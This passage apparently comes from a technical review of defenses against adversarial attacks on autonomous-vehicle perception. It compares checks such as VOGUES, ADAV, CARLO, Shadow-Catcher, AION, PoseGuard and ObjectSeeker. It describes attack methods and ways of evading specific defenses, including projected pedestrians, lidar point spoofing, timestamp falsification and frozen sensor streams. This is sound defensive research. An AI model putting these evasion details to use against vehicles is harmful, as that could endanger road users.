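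VOGUES raised false alarms on 1.78% of the driving samples and 2.98% of the samples from a second dataset, which stood in for surveillance footage. The paper also reports an overall rate of 3.29%, but an average can't be higher than both rates it combines. Weighting the two rates by number of samples gives about 2.3%. Most of the false alarms came from errors in finding parts, for instance when VOGUES found two sets of parts on one object.

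Muller and colleagues also compared how four checks handled an attack that made the detector label stop signs as pedestrians. Three of the checks were mentioned earlier. The fourth, KEMLP, uses rules written by experts, such as requiring a stop sign to be octagonal.

| Check | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 99% | 5% |
| VOGUES | 98.48% | 1.78% |
| KEMLP | 93.75% | 0% |
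| SCEME | 81.67% | 8.33% |

The researchers attribute PercepGuard's higher false positive rate to unusual but harmless movements, such as a driver starting to change lanes and then swerving back. VOGUES depends less on movement, but it needs a clear view. Its false positive rate was 20.2% on images of sports events. These errors often occurred because the detector drew one box around a blurred crowd in which VOGUES found several people. Muller and colleagues expect this to be rare in driving, since vehicle cameras usually have a fixed focus. A dense group of pedestrians at a crossing might still cause the same mismatch.

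VOGUES also needs more computing power than PercepGuard, because it runs two additional image networks. On a laptop with a modest graphics card, it processed 23 images a second. Engineers have to define the parts for every new class, which is simple for traffic lights but hard for trees.

### How much stronger an attack on VOGUES must be

According to the paper's abstract, an adaptive attack that also evades VOGUES has to change the image 30 times as strongly as earlier attacks on trackers, but the increase given in the introduction is only 49.9%.

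Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and in the detailed results the adaptive attacks changed them by 127.27 on average, which is 49.9% of the full range. The margins of error also agree, since 8.43 out of 255 is the 3.3% that the paper gives. So 49.9% is very probably the size of the change itself, and the introduction is wrong to call it an increase over an ordinary attack. The two statements are then compatible if an ordinary attack changes each pixel by about 4 steps out of 255. The paper doesn't state this value, but it describes the ordinary changes as almost imperceptible.

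An average change of half the pixel range is very visible. Without the fifth step, which follows the parts over time, the figure was only 21.9%. Attackers can move a person's limbs elsewhere in the image fairly easily, but the person then tends to look contorted, and correcting the posture takes much stronger changes.

However, strong changes are difficult only for attackers with limited equipment. In a simulation of 40 drives, Muller and colleagues let the attacker change only surfaces that a projector could reach, but with unlimited brightness, and the attacks still succeeded about 85% of the time. When the attacker used a small real projector, VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that had fooled the vehicle's perception. The researchers estimate that a projector bright enough for daylight would cost about $375,000, so the protection depends on the price of bright projectors, at least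 for attacks that use light.

### Comparing the scene with half a second earlier

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes another way to notice missing objects. Its check, ADAV, compares the detector's current output with its output from half a second earlier. Cars and pedestrians don't normally disappear all at once, so a large difference suggests that an adversarial patch has come into view.

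ADAV measures the difference as the mean squared error between the two raw outputs, each containing 25,200 candidate boxes. The error averaged 25.5 for two clean images and 46.9 when the second image contained a patch. If the error exceeds a threshold, ADAV calculates which pixels contributed most to it, covers the most suspicious regions with a neutral color and runs the detector again. Calculating the pixels' contributions requires gradients from inside the detector, so ADAV wouldn't work with a supplier's detector that returns only boxes.

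Mu tested ADAV on 100 clean BDD100K videos and on copies with a digital patch moving through the scene. For large patches, ADAV flagged 95% of attacked images, and 83% of its alarms were correct. Together with the reported accuracy of 88%, these figures imply that it flagged nearly one in five clean images. For small patches, it flagged only 52% of attacked images, although small patches also do less damage.

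Mu considers the false alarms tolerable because the second step may find nothing suspicious in a clean image, in which case it leaves the image alone. The accuracy scores support this. With ADAV, the detector's mAP on clean video fell only from 0.46 to 0.44. On attacked video, it rose from 0.22 to 0.36, recovering a little over half of the accuracy lost to the attack. The system processed 56 clean images a second instead of 63, but only 20 attacked ones.

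These averages don't reveal a weakness in the design. Whenever ADAV finds no attack, it stores the current output as a reference for the image half a second later. If it misses an attack, the output with the missing objects becomes the reference, and the next comparison may find little difference. The patches in the test also suppressed most or all of the objects in view. An attack that removed only one pedestrian would change the output much less but could be just as dangerous.

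### Watching the vehicle's own movement

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) monitors the vehicle itself instead of the detected objects. It is based on the observation that physical attacks tend to work intermittently. A patch on a stop sign may work at 15 meters, fail at 12 and work again at 10, because its apparent size, angle and lighting change as the vehicle approaches. The vehicle may then brake, accelerate and brake again, and its motion sensors record this.

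VisionGuard combines GPS and inertial sensor readings into an estimate of the vehicle's position, heading and speed. A statistical model then predicts the same values from the recent past, once over a short period and once over a longer one. If the vehicle's motion differs too much from both predictions, VisionGuard issues a warning and starts adding up the differences. If the total passes a limit within a set time, VisionGuard reports an attack and triggers a safe response such as braking. Otherwise, it cancels the warning.

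Since VisionGuard doesn't use the detector's output, it can work against removal, creation and misclassification attacks, and on vehicles that combine a camera with lidar. Han and colleagues tested it against nine published attacks in two driving simulators and with a physical vehicle. They report that it had higher detection rates and responded faster than two other defenses.

Han and colleagues also support the idea with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the chance of fooling the detector in every image falls exponentially with the number of images. This is plausible for a sticker on a sign, which the vehicle approaches from far away, but less convincing for a screen on the car ahead, which stays at nearly the same distance and can change its picture. They exclude such moving or changing attacks and assume that nobody falsifies the GPS or inertial data.

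The larger problem is that VisionGuard can react only after an attack has affected the vehicle's motion. If a patch hides an obstacle continuously, the vehicle drives smoothly toward it and VisionGuard has nothing unusual to detect. VisionGuard can also raise a false alarm when a vehicle brakes hard for a real child, because this too departs from the predicted motion. It waits before raising an alarm to separate brief disturbances from attacks, but the delay leaves the vehicle less time to respond.

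### Correcting the class instead of raising an alarm

PercepGuard reports that a class is wrong but doesn't give the planner a better one. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, is designed to supply the right class. It combines an object's fixed properties, its behavior and its relations to other objects in a conditional random field, a statistical model used here to find the set of classes that best fits the whole scene. For example, a "person" who moves in line with a column of cars would fit better as a car.

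The most recent defense of this type, *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), uses PhySense as its main point of comparison. It predicts each object's class twice, once mainly from appearance and once from motion data (position, size, velocity and acceleration). It separates the slow trend in these data from the fast jitter and uses both in its test, because attacks tend to make bounding boxes unstable. Man and colleagues had noticed this jitter on the road.

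Both predictions are lists of probabilities, and the defense measures how far apart they are. For each class, it takes the difference between the two probabilities and multiplies it by the logarithm of their ratio. The sum over all classes is the conflict score:

$$E = \sum_y \big(P_{\text{motion}}(y) - P_{\text{appearance}}(y)\big)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{motion}}(y)}{P_{\text{appearance}}(y)}$$

Suppose there are only two classes and the probability of "person" is 70% based on appearance. If it is 60% based on motion, the score is 0.04. If it is only 30% based on motion, the score is 0.68. The vehicle keeps the class based on appearance when the score is below a threshold of 0.2 and switches to the class based on motion when the score is above it. In the plotted examples, the score stayed around 0.05 for normal objects and rose to between 0.6 and 0.9 under attack.

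On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the defense restored the correct class in 92.1% of the cases where an attack had changed it, and it took 19 milliseconds per image. The older method, apparently PhySense, restored it in 86.5% of cases and took 42 milliseconds. When the attacks used small projected patterns, the new defense restored the correct class in 83.5% of cases and PhySense in 72.8%. The new defense's rate fell to 72.4% against adaptive attackers who tried to keep the conflict score low. All of these attacks were simulated on recorded data.

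The researchers call the defense a plug-in module because it leaves the detector's weights unchanged. When they moved it to other detectors without retraining it, it still restored the correct class in more than 71% of cases. But it needs the detector's internal image features as well as its boxes, so it depends more on the detector than PercepGuard does. Its training included examples of one patch attack, but it also worked against two other kinds of attack.

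Correcting the class is riskier than only raising an alarm, because the defense may replace a correct class with a wrong one when the conflict score is too high for a harmless reason. For instance, it might relabel a person on an electric scooter as a "bicycle". Hard braking by an ordinary car briefly pushed the score to the threshold or slightly above it, and the scores of attacked and normal objects overlapped more for pedestrians and cyclists, whose movement is less regular. Man and colleagues prefer to send the planner a warning and leave the object in place.

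### Objects that do not exist

Muller and colleagues recommend running VOGUES together with other checks. Combining it with PercepGuard makes sense because VOGUES can detect the removal and hijacking attacks that PercepGuard misses, while PercepGuard can detect some of the created objects that VOGUES accepts. For example, a picture of a stop sign on the back of a truck moves along the road, which real stop signs don't do, and PercepGuard detected every such attack in the road tests. However, the vehicle then has to deal with false alarms from both checks.

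Neither check is likely to detect a realistic picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road ahead. The figure has a head and limbs, so VOGUES can match them to the track. It also stays in one place and looks larger as the vehicle approaches, much as a person standing there would, so PercepGuard has no basis for rejecting the class. The other methods don't address this attack either. Han and colleagues exclude projected figures from VisionGuard's scope, Mu tested ADAV only on vanishing objects, and the 2026 defense deals with real objects that are assigned the wrong class.

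## Comparing the answers of several models or sensors

A lidar would measure flat road where the camera image shows a pedestrian projected onto the road. Comparing two sources can therefore reveal attacks that a test of one source would miss, if the attack doesn't affect both in the same way. The second source can be another sensor, another vehicle or, cheapest of all, a second model that analyzes the same image.

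### Matching boxes with masks

Chen and colleagues at Qualcomm compare a detector's labeled boxes with the output of a segmentation model, which gives each object a label and a mask that covers its pixels. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and are in the same place. The test for location might require the detector's box and the box around the mask to overlap by at least half of the total area they cover.

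The check divides the number of matches by the number of objects that each model found, and combines the two results into a consistency score C:

$$C_{\text{det}}=\frac{\text{matches}}{\text{boxes}}\qquad C_{\text{seg}}=\frac{\text{matches}}{\text{masks}}\qquad C=\frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}}+C_{\text{seg}}}$$

C is the harmonic mean of C_seg and C_det, which stays closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average does. If an attack made the detector report dozens of nonexistent objects as well as the real ones, C_seg would stay high because every mask would still have a matching box, but C_det would be low and pull C down. The table shows the calculation for three hypothetical scenes.

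| Scene | Boxes | Masks | Matches | C_det | C_seg | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street, no attack | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.78 |
| Attack fills the detector's output with false objects | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Attack hides one pedestrian from the detector | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The check raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts the ordinary street and flags the scene with 40 boxes. At 0.8, it would also flag the ordinary street, and at 0.05 it would miss the attack.

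No sensible threshold catches the hidden pedestrian, because the two models agree about everything else in the image and C is higher than in the ordinary street. C describes the whole image, but a crash may depend on a single object. The check could instead raise an alarm for every box or mask without a match, as VOGUES does with tracks and body parts. But the ordinary street has three unmatched boxes and one unmatched mask, so that rule would cause many false alarms.

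### Two models that make different mistakes

Chen and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 images from BDD100K, with six detectors and five segmentation models. They attacked each of the 11 models separately with projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in small steps that increase the model's error. The attack took 40 steps and could change each pixel by up to 16/255 (about 6%) of its range. They then ran every model on every set of attacked images, which gave results for all 30 pairings of a detector with a segmentation model.

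The check is likely to fail when an attack on one model also fools the other, and this happened often. An attack designed for the detector Faster R-CNN reduced its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18 (out of 100). The same images reduced the mAP of the segmentation model Mask R-CNN from 19.8 to 1.5, although the attack did not use that model. An attack on Mask R-CNN reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 30.2 to 8.8.

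However, the two models failed in different ways. Under the attack on Faster R-CNN, that model reported far more false objects than Mask R-CNN did, especially riders and motorcycles. Their false objects also differed in size, so few of them matched and C was low. Of the 30 pairs, this was one of the best, with an AUC of 0.999. (A later section deals with whether similar or different models make the better pair.)

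The paper's abstract describes the best result as "99.9% detection", but that result is an AUC, which isn't the share of attacks detected. In a separate comparison with RobustDet, a detector with built-in robustness, the check did flag 99.9% of the attacked images, but Chen and colleagues don't report the corresponding false positive rate.

Weaker attacks were harder to detect. When the attack could change pixels by at most 4/255, the models' outputs differed less than under the full attack, but the mAP of Faster R-CNN still fell by more than a third, to 18.7. An attacker who needs the model to get only one object wrong might settle for a weaker attack.

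Chen and colleagues also tried two attacks on both models at once. The joint attack increases the sum of the two models' errors. The adaptive attack adds a term that rewards similar outputs:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\beta\,L_{\text{con}}+(1-\beta)(L_{\text{det}}+L_{\text{seg}})$$

L_det and L_seg measure the errors of the two models. L_con measures how similar the models' candidate objects are before each model discards duplicates, and β sets how much weight the attacker gives to agreement.

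| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack still ruined both models' outputs, and it raised the average score from 0.10 or less to 0.52. A threshold of 0.5 would probably miss many of these images. The AUC was still 0.95 at the highest weight reported (β = 0.995), because clean images scored much higher on average. But the accuracy figures match only one pair from the main experiment, a RetinaNet detector with Mask R-CNN, so this result apparently doesn't cover the other 29. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a better formula for the attack is possible. In particular, L_con compares candidate objects rather than the final matches that C counts.

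All of these attacks altered stored images digitally. Chen and colleagues did one physical test, in which a vehicle with a front camera approached a printed stop sign from 50 meters away. The pattern on the sign was designed to fool the detector, which missed the sign at 25 and 20 meters. The segmentation model still found it, and the check detected the conflict while the vehicle was driving. The vehicle logged the alarm but did not react to it. The test shows that the check can run on a vehicle's processor, but it involved only one sign and an attack that did not target the segmentation model.

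### Laser beams that pass through a car

A second model can't help when the image itself is convincing, as with the projected pedestrian. Lidar data allow a different kind of test, because laser beams can't pass through solid objects. Researchers first used this fact against attacks on the lidar itself.

A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time their reflections take to return. An attacker can send false pulses back, which makes points appear where there is nothing. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues could reliably add up to 200 points this way. A real car a few meters ahead returns about 2,000 points, but little more than 60 false points made three widely used types of lidar detector report a car in over 80% of cases.

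The detectors accept so few points because a car that is mostly hidden behind another car also returns only a few. They don't take into account that nothing is hiding the false car. Sun and colleagues' check, CARLO, examines each box that the detector reports in two ways:

- The *laser penetration test* looks at the wedge of space that extends from the sensor through the box and beyond it. It calculates what share of the points in this wedge lie behind the box. For a real car the share is small, because the car stops most of the beams.
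- The *free-space test* divides the box into cubes with sides of 25 centimeters and calculates the share of cubes that the beams crossed without hitting anything. A false car consists almost entirely of such empty cubes.

The free-space test separates real from false cars more reliably, but it takes about 100 milliseconds per car. CARLO therefore starts with the penetration test, which takes about 5 milliseconds, and uses the slower test only for boxes that remain unclear. This brings the average to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

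CARLO reduced the average success rate of the attacks to 5.5%. For attacks with the largest number of false points, the rate fell from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. Of the boxes that CARLO rejected, at least 99.5% were false, and the few real cars among them were at least 40 meters away. But every test scene contained an inserted false car, so real cars would make up a much larger share of the rejected boxes in ordinary traffic.

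CARLO did not lower the detector's accuracy on real cars, and in most cases raised it slightly. It also rejected some of the detector's own false detections, such as a flower bed labeled as a car, so a test based on physics can help even when nobody is attacking.

Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, since a smaller box contains less empty space. The attack failed because it could only move all the false points together, which hardly changed the size of the box. The protection also depends on the 200-point limit, which is set by the attacker's equipment, not physics. Sun and colleagues then built the same information about hidden objects into a new detector, which reduced the attack's success rate further, to 2.3%, but required training a new model.

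### Missing and unexplained shadows

CARLO works less well for people, because a real pedestrian or cyclist returns few points. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) counted an average of about 206 points per pedestrian, 174 per cyclist and 478 per car in KITTI, a German driving dataset. An attacker who can fake 200 points can therefore imitate a pedestrian in full.

Hau and colleagues check the space behind an object. A real object blocks the laser beams and leaves an area without points behind it, like a shadow. In 120 KITTI scenes, they found such a shadow for 597 of 607 objects. The exceptions included four of the 45 pedestrians. An object may have no recognizable shadow if, for example, another object stands directly behind it.

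Shadow-Catcher takes the detector's box and draws lines from the lidar to its corners. The two outermost lines mark the sides of the expected shadow, and its length follows from similar triangles:

$$l=d\,\frac{h}{H-h}$$

Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the lidar's height. If the lidar is 2 meters above the ground, an object 1 meter high whose far side is 8 meters away casts a shadow 8 meters long. Shadow-Catcher then scores the points it finds in this area, giving less weight to those that are probably measurement errors. If there are too many points for a real shadow, a small classifier determines whether the object is fake or someone has added points to a real object's shadow.

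The second possibility matters because attackers can target the check itself. An attacker who knows about Shadow-Catcher could put false points behind a real pedestrian so that the vehicle dismisses the pedestrian as false. Hau and colleagues designed such an attack and report that the check withstood it. Overall, Shadow-Catcher identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy and told the two causes apart with 96% accuracy, taking between 3 and 21 milliseconds per object.

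Its main limitation is range, which the researchers put at about 10 meters. A vehicle traveling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds. Adding a false point removes the real point that the same beam would have measured farther away, so an attacker can erase parts of the road behind a false object. Close to the vehicle, this isn't enough to create a convincing shadow because the lidar measures 859 points on a 2-by-2-meter patch of ground at 5 to 10 meters, compared with 196 at 15 to 20 meters. The researchers consider the range sufficient against false objects placed just ahead to force a sudden stop. They also write that no defense would be viable if attackers could match the density of the lidar's own points.

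The earlier lidar checks can only examine objects that the detector has reported. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, reverse the test to find objects the detector has missed. They search the point cloud for empty areas and then look for whatever is blocking the beams, since an object that an attacker has hidden from the detector still casts a shadow. They report that the method matches shadows to objects accurately and gives a precise distance.

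The 2020 checks examined boxes from lidar detectors, but the same principle should also expose the image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. If the laser beams pass through the place where the camera reports a person, nobody is standing there. A vehicle would first have to convert the camera's flat box into a three-dimensional position, and an error in that step could make the check reject a real pedestrian.

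### Camera and lidar data from different moments

Vehicles with both sensors often feed their data into a single detector, which is called fusion. This can make the detector more accurate, but it creates a weakness that the previous checks don't cover. A camera may record 30 to 60 images a second and a lidar 10 to 20 scans, so the software has to match images to scans. It usually pairs those with the closest timestamps, as long as the difference is within a set tolerance, without comparing their content.

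*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attack, DejaVu, leaves the images and scans unchanged but falsifies their timestamps, so the software combines a current image with an old scan. If the lidar records 10 scans a second, a scan that is one step too old shows an oncoming car traveling at 50 km/h about 1.4 meters from its current position.

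Delaying the lidar by one scan reduced the mAP for cars by up to 88.5%. In a tracking test, delaying the camera by three images reduced accuracy for cars by 73%. In a driving simulation, the attack caused collisions and unnecessary braking. Unlike attacks that use a sticker or a projector, it requires access to the vehicle's internal network or software, for instance through a compromised control unit.

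PercepGuard would not notice such an attack, because an old lidar scan shows real cars that move like cars. The same group therefore developed AION, a check that compares the content of the two data streams. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works:

1. A small neural network turns each image and each scan into a list of 256 numbers. Its training makes the lists similar when the image and the scan come from the same moment.
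2. AION compares several recent images with several recent scans and enters the similarities in a grid, with images along one side and scans along the other.
3. An algorithm called dynamic time warping finds the path through the grid with the highest total similarity. If the sensors are synchronized, this path is the diagonal, where each image meets the scan from the same moment.
4. If the path leaves the diagonal or its total similarity drops, the anomaly score rises, and AION raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

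The first step is harder than it seems, because two moments a tenth of a second apart look almost the same. Training that treated every mismatched pair as equally wrong would teach the network to ignore this resemblance. AION's training instead multiplies the penalty for similarity between mismatched pairs by a weight that grows with the time between them:

$$\lambda_{ij}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{|i-j|}{\tau}\right)$$

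Here i and j are the positions of the image and the scan in the sequence, and τ controls how quickly the weight rises toward 1. This allows neighboring moments, but not distant ones, to remain fairly similar.

In the tests, AION used a window of three moments, so the total similarity along the diagonal is close to 3 when the sensors are synchronized. Shahriar and colleagues simulated seven kinds of false timing, including random delays, a slow drift and frozen frames, on recordings from KITTI and nuScenes. The average AUC was about 0.95 both for attacks on the camera alone and for attacks on the lidar alone.

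The abstract gives an average AUC of 0.92 "on most attacks" that affect both sensors. This figure leaves out two of the seven attacks. The AUC was 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes when the attacker froze both streams together, and about 0.5, no better than guessing, when the attacker played both backwards. With these two attacks included, the average for attacks on both sensors is about 0.75.

An AUC of 0.1 is far worse than guessing. It means that AION usually rated the frozen data as more normal than live data, probably because frozen images and scans match each other perfectly. Shahriar and colleagues point out that frozen data look the same as live data from a stationary vehicle with nothing moving around it. They suggest adding motion sensors or data from the vehicle's internal network, which would show that the vehicle is driving. PercepGuard uses the vehicle's speed in a similar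 way.

AION adds 3.26 milliseconds per comparison on an ordinary graphics card from 2018. That time covers the small network and the path search, but not the initial processing of the images and scans, which the nuScenes version takes from the fusion model. AION doesn't need boxes or classes, so it can also work with models that don't output them, but it can't tell whether the detector has given an object the right class.

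### Comparing the shared view with the vehicle's own

The second source of information can also be another vehicle. In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from it behind others. They usually send feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a model calculates from the lidar data, because raw data would take too much bandwidth. Each vehicle then fuses the maps it receives with its own.

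A participating vehicle with a valid identity can send false data. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, describe an attack that shifts a real car's reported position by up to half a meter per frame, for example toward the victim's lane, without adding or removing any object. The victim's tracker treats the shifts as movement, much as in tracker hijacking, and its prediction software predicts that the car will cut in. In simulated drives, this made the victim brake unnecessarily on 9 of 12 roads.

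Earlier defenses compare large parts of the scene and mostly miss such small shifts. In simulated and real traffic recordings, they detected fewer than 14% of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues propose a check called PoseGuard, which concentrates on a few objects:

1. It selects the objects whose predicted paths come close to the vehicle's own planned path.
2. For each of them, it compares the fused detection with what the detector finds using only the vehicle's own sensors. If the two boxes overlap enough and their centers are close enough, PoseGuard accepts the object.
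3. If they disagree, it cuts out the area around the object from every vehicle's feature map and measures how much these pieces differ. It raises an alarm if the difference is greater than in 95% of clean cases.

The comparison between the fused view and the vehicle's own view thus only filters the objects, and the alarm depends on the feature maps. The filter has to be strict. If an attacker shifts a 2-meter-wide car half a meter to the side, the false box and the true box still share 60% of the area they cover together. They would match under the example rule that Chen and colleagues give for boxes and masks, so PoseGuard would never reach the third step if it used that limit alone.

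Zhang and colleagues used only the third step in their main test of single frames, so that test doesn't show whether the filter lets attacks through. With shifts of 0.5 to 2 meters, the third step detected 96% to 99% of the full attacks on simulated data and 80.5% on data from real vehicles, at a false positive rate of 5%. In the driving scenarios, where each shift was at most half a meter, the detection rates were 58% to 84% on simulated data and 49% to 53% on real data.

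PoseGuard mainly detects that the attacker has amplified the false features to outweigh those from honest vehicles. Without this amplification, it detected only 9% of the single-frame attacks on real data. By the paper's measure, 58% of these weaker attacks still succeeded, compared with 76% of the full ones. An attacker can therefore usually evade PoseGuard by accepting a lower success rate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it "is not an assured cure".

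### What a vehicle needs for each comparison

Each comparison depends on equipment or data that a vehicle already on the road may not have.

| Check | Sensors and connections | Data it must be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Box and mask comparison | One camera | Boxes and labels from a detector and a segmentation model |
| CARLO and Shadow-Catcher | Lidar | The detector's 3D boxes and the raw point cloud |
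| AION | Camera and lidar | Processed features from both sensors |
| PoseGuard | Lidar and a radio link to other equipped vehicles | Every vehicle's feature map and a detection made without shared data |

A car with only cameras can use just the first check, because a software update can't add a lidar. If the manufacturer also has to add a segmentation model, both models have to recognize the same classes, because a "truck" in one model's output can't match a "vehicle" in the other's. The box and mask comparison ran at 20 images a second on the researchers' hardware, and the two models together took up 350 megabytes. An older car that processes 30 images a second might have to check only some of them.

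A robotaxi with cameras and lidar has the sensors for most of these checks, but its software must also give them the data. If a supplier's perception system returns only final bounding boxes, CARLO and Shadow-Catcher also need direct access to the lidar. AION needs features from inside the fusion model or from separate networks, which take additional computing time. Shahriar and colleagues used separate, already trained networks on KITTI, so access to the fusion model is not essential.

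PoseGuard also depends on other equipped vehicles. If none is nearby, there are no feature maps to compare, although there is also no shared data to attack. With only two vehicles, a large difference shows that their data conflict but not which vehicle is wrong. The filter in the second step is least useful for objects that the vehicle can't see, such as a cyclist behind a truck. The vehicle's own detector finds nothing there, so the two views disagree even when the other vehicle sends correct data. These hidden objects are the main reason for sharing data, and for them the decision depends entirely on the feature maps.

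## Checking the camera image before or around the detector

The comparisons in the previous section need a second model, another sensor or another vehicle. A car with one camera and one detector can still check the image. It can run the detector several times with different parts of the image covered, in case one part contains an adversarial patch. It can also use a model of ordinary road images to look for regions that don't fit.

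### Covering the patch

A patch can fool a detector only if it appears in the input image. Covering the patch with a blank rectangle would probably let the detector find the objects that were still visible. Because engineers don't know where the patch is, masking defenses cover many regions in turn and run the detector on each partly covered copy.

Suppose the image is 416 by 416 pixels and the patch is at most 32 by 32. A 32-pixel mask would have to be placed at all 148,225 possible positions to be sure of covering the patch. A 64-pixel mask that moves in steps of 33 pixels needs only 144 positions, because every possible patch then lies completely inside the mask in at least one of them. Larger masks require fewer detector runs, but each mask hides more of the road.

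When a mask covers the whole patch, the masked copy contains none of the attacker's pixels. It is identical to the copy that the same mask would produce from the image without the patch, so the detector gives the same output for both. The attacker can't influence this output, even with full knowledge of the detector and the masks. Researchers can therefore prove that a defense protects a particular object against every patch of a given size, instead of testing attacks one by one. They call such a defense certified.

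But the vehicle can't identify which copy is free of the patch, and the attacker may control the results on the others. A certified defense has to combine all the results so that the manipulated ones can't cancel the correct one.

### How ObjectSeeker combines the copies

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, developed a masking defense against removal attacks that works with any detector and needs no training. It also doesn't need to know the size of the patch, because it covers large parts of the image instead of small squares:

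1. It divides the image with 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones.
2. For each line, it covers everything on one side and runs the detector, then does the same with the other side.
3. It runs the detector once more on the uncovered image.
4. It discards a box from a covered copy if more than 60% of the box lies inside a box of the same class from the uncovered image. The two boxes probably show the same object.
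5. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap strongly and adds them to the detector's output.

ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. If a patch on the left of the image makes the detector miss a pedestrian on the right, ObjectSeeker can cover everything to the left of a line between them, which removes the patch and leaves the pedestrian visible.

The fourth step seems to give the attacker an opening. A patch could make the detector draw a false box on the uncovered image, so that ObjectSeeker discards the correct box. But the false box has to cover more than 60% of the correct one, so it usually covers part of the pedestrian too. Let M be the area of the correct box, S the part of it that extends beyond the pedestrian, and O the area of the pedestrian's true box. The false box then covers more than this share of the pedestrian:

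$$\frac{0.6\,M-S}{O}$$

For example, if O is 100, M is 50 and S is 10, the false box must cover more than 20% of the pedestrian. The vehicle still has a box labeled "person" in roughly the right place. The proof holds for that pedestrian if the result is above zero for every patch position the researchers consider.

ObjectSeeker adds the missing object to the output instead of raising an alarm. Xiang and colleagues count this as an advantage because there can be no false alarms, but an extra box in the vehicle's path could make the vehicle brake just as a false alarm would. The method produces a few extra boxes on clean images, which is one reason it lowered mAP by about one point.

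### How many objects the proofs cover

An earlier method needs far less computing time and does raise an alarm. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds a second network that estimates where the image contains objects of any kind. Each local estimate uses a region of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a few of them. On a 416-by-416 image, a 32-pixel patch reaches a block of about 8 by 8 estimates in a grid of 48 by 48. DetectorGuard also sets negative values to zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at most reduce the affected estimates to zero. If the remaining estimates still reveal the object, the proof holds.

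DetectorGuard raises an alarm when the network finds a cluster of object-like estimates that no box from the detector covers. If the detector reports a box and the network finds nothing there, DetectorGuard accepts the box. This keeps false alarms down, because the small regions make the network much less accurate than an ordinary detector.

Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods on VOC and COCO, two datasets of everyday photographs, using the same detector and a square patch that covers 1% of the image. The table gives the share of objects for which each method has a proof.

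| Dataset and method | Patch far from the object | Patch near the object | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The detector found 80% of the VOC objects and 60% of the COCO objects at the settings used, so no method could have scored higher than that. The last column matters most for driving, since an attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign or a screen on the back of a car. It also gives the result for an attacker who can choose any position. In each dataset, more than four fifths of the objects have no proof from ObjectSeeker against such an attacker. Many of these objects are tiny, and nearly half of those in COCO are smaller than the patch, which could cover them completely.

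An object without a proof isn't necessarily easy to hide. The proofs allow for the worst possible patch, including colors that no printer could produce. But the proofs that do exist promise less than one might expect:

- They cover only removal attacks with a single patch. With two patches of half the size, ObjectSeeker had a proof for just 5.1% of objects when the patches could be on the object.
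- A box counts as a success if it has the right class and covers any part of the object. A box around the entire image would qualify. A stricter version of ObjectSeeker requires a better fit, but its proofs apply only to patches far from the object.
- Each proof requires the object's true position and a clean image. Researchers can calculate the share of protected objects in a test set, but a vehicle can't tell whether the pedestrian ahead is one of them.

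ObjectSeeker may even make creation attacks easier. It keeps boxes from every copy, so a patch that makes the detector report a nonexistent car has to work on only one of the copies in which the patch is visible.

On KITTI, the only driving dataset in their tests, Xiang and Mittal had proofs for 30.6% of objects when the patch was far away and for 2.1% when it was on the object. DetectorGuard raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean images. At 30 images a second, that would average one false alarm every two seconds.

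DetectorGuard roughly doubles the computing time if the vehicle has one graphics processor. ObjectSeeker can process 25 images a second, but only with eight graphics processors and other optimizations. Xiang and colleagues suggest applying it to only some of the images in real-time systems.

### Certified masking in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still presents ObjectSeeker as a certified defense for detectors in vehicles. Several newer papers improve masking, but apparently for classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. *CertMask* (2025) calculates a set of masks guaranteed to cover the patch and reduces the work needed for a proof. It leaves patches of unknown size to future research. ObjectSeeker avoids this problem by covering whole sides of the image.

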